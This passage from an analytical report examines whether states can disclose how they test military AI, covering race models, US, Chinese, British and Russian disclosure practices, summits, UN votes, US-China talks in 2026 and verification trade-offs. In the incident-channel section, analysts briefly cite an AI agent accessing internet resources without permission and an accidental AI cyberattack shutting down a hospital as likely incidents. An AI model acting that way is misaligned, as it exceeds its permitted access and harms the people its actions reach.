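With a delay of 0.5, a willing rival would respond so quickly that stopping first is better than racing forever. In the paper's figures for this level of trust, early stopping fails when the average delay falls to about 2.3, and stopping becomes possible again when it falls further, to about 0.56.

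The recovery is weak at first. With a delay of 0.5, if two willing companies each see an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing, the upper limit on the chance that they race forever is still about 90 per cent. If each saw a 50 per cent chance, the limit would be less than 1 per cent.

At these settings, the harmful effect also arises only if a company thinks there is about a 7 to 12 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. More trusting companies never enter the low-trust zone as detection improves. The exact figures warrant some caution because the paper's illustration uses a discount rate of 0.1, while its stated assumptions require a rate above 0.25, although the formulas still give finite payoffs.

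A government that believes its rival will never take testing seriously is like a company that has very little trust in its rivals. Moderately better information about the rival's tests might only encourage it to wait and see. It would need much faster information, or some other reason to trust the rival, to change its mind.

Weapons also differ from this model because they stay dangerous while in service, whereas the danger in the model ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a version in which risks persist. In that version, only a growing risk gives anyone a reason to stop. A high but steady risk is no longer enough, because stopping would not remove it.

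### Seeing capabilities late

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models companies that can speed up, slow down or restart whenever they like. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that the companies can't influence. Disaster is possible only when the leading company's capability exceeds what current safety knowledge can make safe. Companies can race, or they can "pace" by advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

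Because rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a fixed delay, a company that secretly races can build a lead before they find out. The lead equals the delay multiplied by the difference between racing speed and pacing speed. The rival may then start racing too, but it can't catch up because both would be moving at top speed.

How much a lag in seeing a rival's progress matters depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, companies won't pace even if the lag is almost zero. If the risk is high, pacing can survive any lag, because racing is too dangerous even for a company that nobody is watching. In between, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough.

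The limit on lag can vary greatly within that middle range. In an example with the growth and discount rates from one of the paper's illustrations, safety improves at half of racing speed and the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Pacing is then impossible if that rate is below 0.5, and possible with any lag if it is 1 or more. Companies can tolerate a lag of up to 0.09 units of time at a rate of 0.6, and up to 0.61 at a rate of 0.9.

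Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. This would help only in the middle range, and even there, it remains an equilibrium for both companies to race, however short the lag is. Early information therefore makes restraint possible but does not ensure it.

### From companies to armies

Both papers mention in a footnote that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they model companies that maximise profits. Those companies learn about each other's development, such as whether a rival has stopped or how capable its AI has become. Neither paper models testing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety improves by itself, so a company can't make its technology safer by running more trials.

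Applying these results to military testing is therefore an inference, based on the idea that a state that secretly skips trials is like a company that secretly races, because both gain an advantage until a rival finds out and responds. If so, the sooner a state can see its rival's testing, the less reason it has to fear secretly skipped trials, and the less its rival gains by skipping them.

The comparison with companies is weaker in two respects. A company eventually releases its product, so outsiders learn roughly what it can do. An army can skip trials and field a weapon without outsiders ever learning how it was tested, unless something goes wrong. The detection lag could therefore be far longer for testing than for capability, and might never end. An army may also gain less by racing. In the model, a company that races gains a permanent lead, while an army that skips six months of trials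 gains six months and may lose them repairing faults in the field.

### What if others follow a state that cuts its tests?

A state that sees its rival stop testing has a reason to stop too. If the rival had hidden this, the state might have continued testing in the belief that its rival was doing the same.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of their own. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tended to copy an opponent's unsafe moves, but they were also more likely to switch back to safe development after an opponent's safe move. Once the exploratory analysis took the opponent into account, a player's own previous move predicted little.

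In the repeated game, each state's willingness to cut tests if its rival does also gives the rival a reason to keep testing. If A went on testing whatever B did, B could cut its tests and get a payoff of 5 in every round. Transparency lets cuts in testing spread from one state to the other, but B has less reason to start cutting if it knows that A will notice.

Faster detection also allows a milder response. In the example with a discount factor of 0.8, suppose A cuts its tests for a limited time and then resumes them. If A responds one round after B starts cheating, one round of cuts is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If A takes four rounds to respond, it needs six rounds of cuts. A shorter punishment also does less damage if the accusation was false.

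If a careful state A responds to cuts in its rival B's testing by cutting its own, it still fields less-tested weapons for a while, which is an unpleasant way to enforce safety. It could instead cancel a joint exercise or withhold its own test reports, for example. If A prefers to keep testing regardless of what B does, because untested weapons are of little use to it, its threat to cut is not believable. In that case, however, B's conduct doesn't put A's testing at risk.

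The objection is strongest where states have little information but happen to guess correctly. If both are testing and each believes the other is too, a new inspection system can only confirm or weaken that belief. States that suspect each other, as the United States and China do, have more to gain from inspection.

### Would safer weapons see more use?

Better testing can make a technology safer, and states may then use it more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this risk compensation. Similarly, drivers with better brakes may follow other cars more closely.

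*Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race between two states. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a cautious version of the technology, or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the cautious version has a 5 per cent chance of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version's chance of disaster is below about 17 per cent, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits. Above that, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the cautious version.

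Arithmetic from the model gives the chance that the whole contest ends in disaster:

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Risk over the whole contest |
|---|---|
| 22% | about 4% |
| 18% | about 9% |
| 16% | about 17% |
| 8% | about 9% |

Cutting the powerful version's risk from 22 to 16 per cent more than quadruples the overall risk, because both states start using it. Only much larger safety improvements bring the overall risk down again. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium, so the effect doesn't depend on bad luck or misunderstanding.

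The effect is weaker between bitter enemies. If both already deploy their most powerful weapons, making those weapons safer simply lowers the risk. The paper therefore finds that safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, which is also when a rival is least likely to share them.

Fully autonomous weapons are a plausible example. *Safety Not Guaranteed* notes that major powers have held back from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial improvements might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough. A good test record could persuade the government that ran the tests, even if no foreign government saw the results.

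The objection applies more to sharing safety techniques than to revealing how a state tests. Learning that B runs 1,000 trials of each boat doesn't by itself make A's boats safer. But it could encourage A to test more, and A might then trust its boats with riskier missions. States that agree on testing can reduce this danger by also agreeing on use, for instance by keeping autonomous boats a set distance apart. The model also counts only accidents that harm both states, and leaves out the civilians whom a better-tested weapon would have spared.

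### Can a state test well and still race?

A state can test every system thoroughly while developing new ones as fast as it can. A rich state can run trials in parallel, buy more simulators and hire more testers. Its rivals might see excellent test reports and still fall further behind each year.

If a government fears defeat more than accidents, learning that its rival's weapons are reliable will do little to reassure it. Testing alone can then prevent some accidents but won't slow the competition.

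Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an idea of how much visible safety work could add to an agreement that does limit capability. The paper considers two countries that pause the development of advanced AI and watch each other for secret advances. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it began after two years.

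As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to pay for closer monitoring, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. The agreement can last 25.5 months if both countries also carry out matching safety research and each can verify the other's, because this research makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less attractive. Halving the cost of monitoring helps more, extending the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start.

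The figures in months come from an invented scenario with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, so they are not forecasts. Gan counts monitoring only as an expense and leaves out the danger that inspectors learn military secrets. In this scenario, verified safety work extends the agreement by about a third, but the countries still need to watch each other's capabilities. A state that wants its rival to slow down as well as test has to ask for limits on development, which are harder to accept for a government that believes it is winning.

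## What do governments now disclose about how they test military AI?

Governments publish far more about their rules for testing military AI than about what the tests find. The United States discloses more than any other large power, but it publishes its process for approving autonomous weapons and not which ones it has approved. China mostly publishes principles. States have also made promises to each other about testing and openness, but these are voluntary, and several of the biggest military powers have not joined them.

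### The United States

The main American rules are public. Directive 3000.09 sets out two rounds of senior review, and a manual the Pentagon issued in December 2024 covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A foreign planner can read both and learn what American testers are supposed to do.

Test results come mainly from the Pentagon's operational test office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone other than the armed services would judge whether new weapons work, and the law requires it to report every year. In the public edition, the office assesses whether individual major programmes are effective in combat, reliable enough to use and likely to survive an attack. Its verdicts are often unflattering, which makes them more believable. Since the report for 2021, the office has also produced a restricted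 edition with details that the public one lacks.

These reports are less useful for AI than for aircraft or ships. The office concentrates on large programmes, while much military AI comes as software inside a bigger system or in small drones that the services buy in bulk. The reports may show that a command network keeps crashing, but not how often its target-recognition software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

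In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to stop using support contractors. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The office must still publish an annual report, but it has fewer people to observe the trials on which the report is based.

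Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 treats delay as the greater danger. It lists testing and certification among the things that can delay fielding and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also aims to give military users new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the department could in principle waive its requirements. The Pentagon does not publish a running list of waivers or a list of the weapons that have passed senior review.

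Congress is entitled to more information than the public gets. A December 2024 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees every year until 2029 which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. This requirement may restrain American officials, but it does little to inform China or Russia unless someone releases the reports.

### China

Chinese documents on military AI are much more general. In 2021, China addressed a position paper to members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The paper calls on states to keep weapons under human control, make AI more reliable and get better at assessing it, but it does not describe how the Chinese army does any of these things.

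In 2022 China gave the same forum a list of five features that make an autonomous weapon "unacceptable": it is lethal, operates without human intervention for its whole mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to go beyond what people expect of it. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, so one that can be switched off would not. China could follow this position in full and still field weapons it had barely tested.

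China's new regulations on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022, but outsiders can see only their outline. State media described performance tests, then trials in conditions close to combat, and further checks once the equipment is in service, a sequence broadly similar to the American one. The regulations cover equipment in general, and the public summaries don't explain what testers should do about software that learns or changes.

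China has no public equivalent of the American test office's annual report, so analysts look for evidence of testing in other sources, such as purchasing records. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), found 343 AI-related contracts among tens of thousands of Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. These records can show that a unit wants a simulator or a set of labelled images, but not whether it then tested anything properly.

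Military journals reveal a little more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worrying about poor data and about how to test and evaluate AI systems. These experts had no obvious reason to invent the problems. But an academic may not know what happens at a secret test range, and many of the articles were already several years old. Access has also become harder, because in 2023 China's largest academic database cut foreign users off from part of its collection.

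### Britain and Russia

Britain, like the United States, publishes its rules for testing military AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) requires project teams to plan for testing throughout a system's life and makes a named senior officer in each major defence organisation responsible for the rules. An older official publication explains how British lawyers review new weapons. But like China, Britain does not regularly publish how particular AI systems performed. Nor does it regularly publish what the lawyers concluded. In 2023 the ministry also declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes it hard to say which British systems count as one.

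Russia has told members of the weapons convention that its defence ministry approved a set of principles for AI in weapons in 2022, but it has published very little about how it applies them. Outsiders learn more about Russian systems from wreckage in Ukraine than from Russian documents, and wreckage is poor evidence of how those systems were tested. Even after an attack, public information does not always show how far humans were involved, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes.

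Britain, China and Russia belong to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires them to check whether each new weapon would be lawful. The United States is not a party to the protocol but carries out its own reviews. A proper legal review of an AI weapon needs test data, because nobody can judge whether the weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians without testing it. All four governments should therefore hold some of the evidence their rivals want, but the protocol does not require them to show it to anyone.

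### The Political Declaration

The most detailed promise about testing is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but China and Russia have not.

States that endorse the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy commit to testing military AI rigorously for clearly defined uses, for as long as the system is in service. If a system keeps learning while in service, they should monitor it to check that its safety features still work. These commitments are close to those in the American directive, as might be expected, since the United States wrote the declaration's first draft.

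The Declaration's transparency commitments are mostly internal. A state's methods, data sources and documentation should be transparent to its own defence personnel, who should be able to audit them. That is useful inside a ministry but gives rivals no information directly. The only outward commitment is to release "appropriate information" about how the state is carrying out the Declaration. Each state decides what is appropriate, so a government could comply fully by publishing a two-page summary every few years.

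The Declaration also has no inspectors or penalties. It did lead endorsing states to meet in March 2024 and form working groups, including one on assurance led by the United States and Bahrain. In such a group, allies can compare testing methods without sharing results, but the states that most need reassurance about each other did not take part.

### Who signs at the summits?

A separate series of summits, known as REAIM, addresses responsible AI in the military domain. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short and very general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, supported a more detailed "blueprint".

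At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States and China this time both declined to sign the non-binding principles. Only 35 of more than 80 participating states accepted them, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, a Norwegian summary of a Reuters report. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine were among those that signed. The principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and, where possible, openness about national systems of oversight.

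That last item is the closest the summits have come to promising disclosure about testing. Most participants did not commit to it, even though the words "where possible" would let them keep a lot secret. Gamereactor attributes this partly to tension between Washington and its European allies. Officials also described a dilemma in which a state that restricts itself may fall behind rivals that do not. This is the safety-performance trade-off from the race models, but here governments applied it to a text that would have restricted them very little. Either they expected the principles to lead to stronger commitments, or they used the dilemma to justify a decision they had made for other reasons.

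### Votes at the United Nations

American policy also changed at the United Nations. In December 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. A year later it voted against the next one, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the other opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The second resolution arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for states to continue discussing the risks and opportunities of military AI and possible rules for it, but it did not commit any state to disclose anything.

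On the same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. Britain, France, Russia and the United States, four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, voted against it. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so their votes are not evidence that they want machines to decide, but they do suggest that the three prefer to make such promises on their own terms.

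Russia has been promoting its own UN resolution on AI development, which expressly excludes military use. A General Assembly committee approved it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Russian diplomats presented it as a call to share AI technology widely and stop a few companies and countries from monopolising it. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

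At the Security Council in September 2026, according to CNews, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. China risks little by taking this position while the United States blocks the idea. China did not sign the modest texts on military AI in Seoul and A Coruña, which is better evidence of what it will disclose.

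### The weapons-convention talks

The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are slower than the summits, but the United States, China and Russia all take part. An expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, and its drafts cover testing.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) would require states to test and evaluate lethal autonomous weapons so that they understand what the weapons can do, where they fail and what effects to expect in different circumstances. States would also have to carry out a new legal review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets, including major software updates.

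The draft is weaker on disclosure to other states. It encourages states to voluntarily share how they conduct legal reviews, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrets. A state could meet all of the draft's requirements well without disclosing anything to its rivals.

The wording may have changed since then, because UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer draft from June 2026 and a final report. The group adopted the report by consensus in September. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chairman secured agreement on a set of elements "without prejudging" what kind of instrument would contain them. States with very different interests therefore accepted a common text, knowing that it might never bind them.

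The next step was a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of that year, and in October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked an agreement.

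Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Disputes over procedure prevented the conference from reviewing how members carry out the existing convention. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes states will one day examine each other's testing of AI weapons, since these members could not review even obligations they accepted long ago.

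### The United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where they apparently did not discuss nuclear decisions. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They also agreed on the need for prudence in developing military AI, and an official Chinese summary included the same point.

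The Lima understanding covers who decides, but not the quality of the information that person receives. If an untested program wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president orders a launch in response, a human has still made the decision. Neither government offered any way for the other to check its nuclear command systems, and it is hard to imagine either doing so.

AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He added that the United States could have these discussions only because it was ahead.

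On 20 September, before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* quotes Bessent calling for "more transparency between the number one and the number two AI powers". China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials ran the talks, and the ministry did not indicate that the armed forces took part.

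The leaders approved the plan a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two official texts, which closely match except in their name for the technology. The White House announced an "SI" dialogue and a channel for SI incidents because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" for both. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed, as a separate item, to speed up work on military crisis communications.

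### What would the incident channel carry?

The September texts don't define the term "incident". An investor whom AFP interviewed for The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who on each side would answer the phone.

Analysts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, mostly described civilian accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks and said both leaders should be told quickly about anything affecting nuclear command.

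Triolo pointed out that to learn about accidents, both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He expected the channel between them to need technical staff and thought its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

A working notification channel would indirectly reveal something about testing, because a government that used it would be admitting that something had gone wrong despite its tests. For the same reason, the government might delay or stay silent. If an army's drone malfunctioned over disputed water, the army would have to weigh the risk that its rival would mistake the malfunction for an attack against the embarrassment of describing a fault that the rival could exploit.

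### Shenzhen and after

On 10 November 2026, Bessent said Washington wanted the two sides to use the next summit to agree to share testing methods and create a direct line for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AFP quoted him as expecting an exchange of best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping human judgement in command.

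Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The account quoted Xi as calling for better communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control at all times, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. This wording covers AI in general and does not single out weapons.

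Bessent went further the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first standard would cover a patrol boat that decides by itself to fire on a drone, but the second probably would not. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" that day, but said in the same remarks that "whoever wins SI wins". In the race models, a belief like that makes states more willing to cut safety.

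The military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The only evidence for it so far is one American official's description of a private conversation. The Chinese account is consistent with that description but does not confirm it.

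Trump and Xi also met President Putin in Shenzhen. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* lists the four points of the declaration that followed, and none is about AI. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If that dialogue happens, it could take up AI in nuclear command.

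By late November neither side had announced that it had actually exchanged testing practices. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December.

### Military systems or commercial models?

The planned exchange on testing seems to cover only commercial models, although no published text rules out military systems. Bessent's phrase "before their release" fits a company putting a model on the market better than an army fielding a weapon, which armies seldom announce. Economic officials are also in charge of the talks, and analysts expect the channel to handle civilian accidents.

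| Arrangement | Military AI? | Testing? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Nuclear understanding, 2024 | Nuclear decisions only | No | Agreed | Agreed |
| Weapons-convention draft, December 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | In the talks, opposes binding rules | In the talks |
| A Coruña principles, 2026 | Yes | Openness about oversight, where possible | Declined | Declined |
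| Incident channel, September 2026 | Undefined | No | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Apparently not | Yes | Expects it | Not publicly confirmed |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | "Major military actions" | No | Announced by Bessent | General statement on human control |

Only the weapons-convention draft covers both military AI and testing and includes both countries in its negotiations. The draft is unfinished, and it would require testing but not disclosure of the results to anyone.

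An exchange about commercial models could still matter to the armed forces. If the Pentagon does put new commercial models into use within 30 days of release, it will have little time to test them itself and will depend more on the developer's testing. Chinese officials who learned how American companies test would then know something about the software behind American military staff work. But they would not know how it behaves when connected to sensors and weapons, or whether the officers using it can tell when it is wrong.

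The willingness to talk may not last either. Bessent has tied it to the American lead, and Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more room to approve the discussions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If China does catch up, American officials will, by their own account, have less reason to keep talking.

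## Can a state show how it tests without showing what its systems can do?

To some extent, a state can. It can publish its rules or name the officials who approve weapons while revealing little about what its systems can do. Evidence that would persuade a suspicious rival is harder to share, because it usually describes the weapon as well as the test. If a state proves that its patrol boats can tell a warship from a ferry in fog, its rival learns that the boats can fight in fog.

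### Enough inspection, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this difficulty is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit weapons. In their model, one state might arm in secret, while the other can inspect it and respond by attacking or arming too. An agreement can work only if inspectors have a good enough chance of catching cheating to deter it, and if what they see doesn't help their own government so much that it would rather break the agreement and attack.

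In the repeated testing game, a state gained 5 by cutting tests alone, a chance of detection above 12.5 per cent per round deterred it from doing so, and keeping the agreement was worth 20 to each state. Now suppose A could attack B's fleet instead. The attack is worth 14 to A without inspections, and each percentage point in the chance of detection adds 0.3, because inspectors also learn where the fleet is weak. A keeps the agreement as long as the chance of detection is no more than 20 per cent, so any level above 12.5 and up to 20 per cent deters both cutting tests and attacking. If inspections revealed twice as much about the fleet's weaknesses, the ceiling would fall to 10 per cent and no level would deter both.

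Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections leaked nothing useful, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and even if inspectors missed some violations. Reducing leaks can therefore help an agreement as much as improving detection.

A rival can badly misread a state's refusal to be inspected, as happened with Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing UN inspectors, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the CIA, which was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. A state that refuses to open its test ranges may likewise have reasons other than hiding bad tests.

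Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they could reveal its weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far some stocks of war material had dwindled. Limits on battleships were easier to agree on because spies could see a battleship under construction, so nobody had to let inspectors in.

In their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to check compliance without revealing everything about their weapons. The United States had first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided that it could not accept its own proposal. The final arrangement included a sensor at one missile plant that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Both governments understood that some violations might go undetected.

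These cases fit the theory well, and Coe and Vaynman chose them to differ widely in period, weapons and states to see how broadly it applies. But a severe trade-off in some negotiations doesn't explain every failure. The cases also concern limits on weapons, whereas a state that promises to test a weapon can still own it. A state usually gains less by breaking a promise to test, so deterring a breach should take less inspection.

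Military AI makes the trade-off worse in other ways. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to explain why some technologies are harder to inspect. Inspectors need to see more when permitted and forbidden uses look alike, and they learn more secrets when the technology is part of many other activities. Targeting software has both problems, because it looks like any other software and runs inside the weapon, next to its sensors and radio links. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that no physical trace would distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones at an AI data centre.

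*The Manhattan Trap* argues that states would accept a fairly high risk of leaks for a treaty on superintelligence, because so much would depend on it. An agreement about testing patrol boats offers much less, so governments will probably tolerate only small leaks.

### What test data give away

A good test report lists the conditions in which a system works and those in which it fails. Engineers need this list to repair the system, and commanders need it to decide where to send the system. An enemy could use the same list to plan an attack.

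Suppose B's boats identify ships correctly 99 per cent of the time in clear weather but only 70 per cent in heavy rain, and it rains heavily on one day in ten. An enemy who attacks on a random day faces an average error rate of about 4 per cent, but one who has read the test report can wait for heavy rain, when the rate is 30 per cent. B could remove the rain results from the report, but A would then have good reason to wonder what else B had left out.

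A test report can reveal sensitive information even if it leaves out the results. If B tests its boats against decoys that imitate one particular American destroyer, A can guess what the boats are for. Inspectors may also notice things unrelated to the test. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that visitors to a data centre could learn about its hardware, the hardware's vulnerabilities and the site's security systems. It adds that some ways of checking a model could uncover properties unknown to its owner, which might help the rival improve its own models.

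### A ladder of disclosure

A state has options between secrecy and a full test report. The table lists six kinds of disclosure, roughly in order of how much a sceptical rival would learn from them about the testing of one particular weapon.

| What the state discloses | What it proves | What it leaks | How the state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | What testers are supposed to do | Almost nothing | Waive the rules or ignore them |
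| Procedures and approving officials | Who is answerable for each decision | How long approval takes, and whom to spy on | Approve weapons without reading the evidence |
| Numbers of trials and failures | A limit on the failure rate in the tested conditions | Roughly how reliable the weapon is | Run easy trials or leave out failures |
| Incident notices | That the state found a fault and admitted it | A fault the rival might trigger on purpose | Stay silent, or call an attack an accident |
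| Observed demonstrations on agreed scenarios | That the weapon passed in front of witnesses | Performance, and whatever else witnesses can record | Rehearse, use special software or hide a human operator |
| Technical proof of the software version | That the tested version is the fielded one | Little if the method works, hardware details if it doesn't | Tamper with the chip or replace it later |

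Published policy is weak evidence, but people inside the government can compare it with what they see at work. An engineer who knows that the rules require sea trials can report that a superior skipped them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes whistleblower programmes among its methods for checking compliance. These programmes would help most in countries where whistleblowers can speak without being imprisoned.

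A rival can check a state's published testing procedures against its staff and budgets. If a test office has too few people to watch the trials it supposedly watched, the procedures are mostly not being followed. The exchange of testing practices that American officials expected in late 2026 would probably cover each side's methods but not its results.

Incident notices are more believable because they embarrass the sender. B can reduce the military disadvantage of sending one by repairing the fault before describing it, as software companies usually do with security flaws. Waiting for a repair would take too long if the fault has just caused a boat to fire on someone, so an urgent notice would have to say that the attack was unintended and explain the technical details later. A year without notices proves little, since B may have had no accidents or may have stopped looking for them.

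A state can rehearse for a demonstration, but choosing the scenarios at random makes this harder. Suppose the two states agree on a list of 300 scenarios, and observers draw ten on the morning of the test. A boat that can handle only 240 of the 300 has about a 10 per cent chance of passing all ten. B could still hide a human operator on shore, so observers would need to block or monitor the boat's radio links. Observers could also learn about the boat's abilities by watching it and possibly by taking measurements with instruments. B could limit what they learn by using targets and distances well within those abilities, which would make the demonstration safer for B but less informative about real combat.

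### What 3,000 clean trials show

Trial counts seem to offer a good compromise, because one number can say a lot about reliability without describing how the weapon works. Suppose B reports that its boats' target-recognition software completed 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If the software's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that comes to about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate it is smaller. A can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians use the "rule of three" as a shortcut, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures.

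One unlucky failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630, and B would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1 in 1,000. Military AI may well require this many trials. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) notes that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases to establish statistical confidence in it.

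An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be worse than it sounds. If B has 100 boats and each identifies ten ships a day, they will make an average of one mistake a day. The consequences depend on what the boats are allowed to do without asking a person, and could range from a wrong label on a screen to a missile fired at a ferry.

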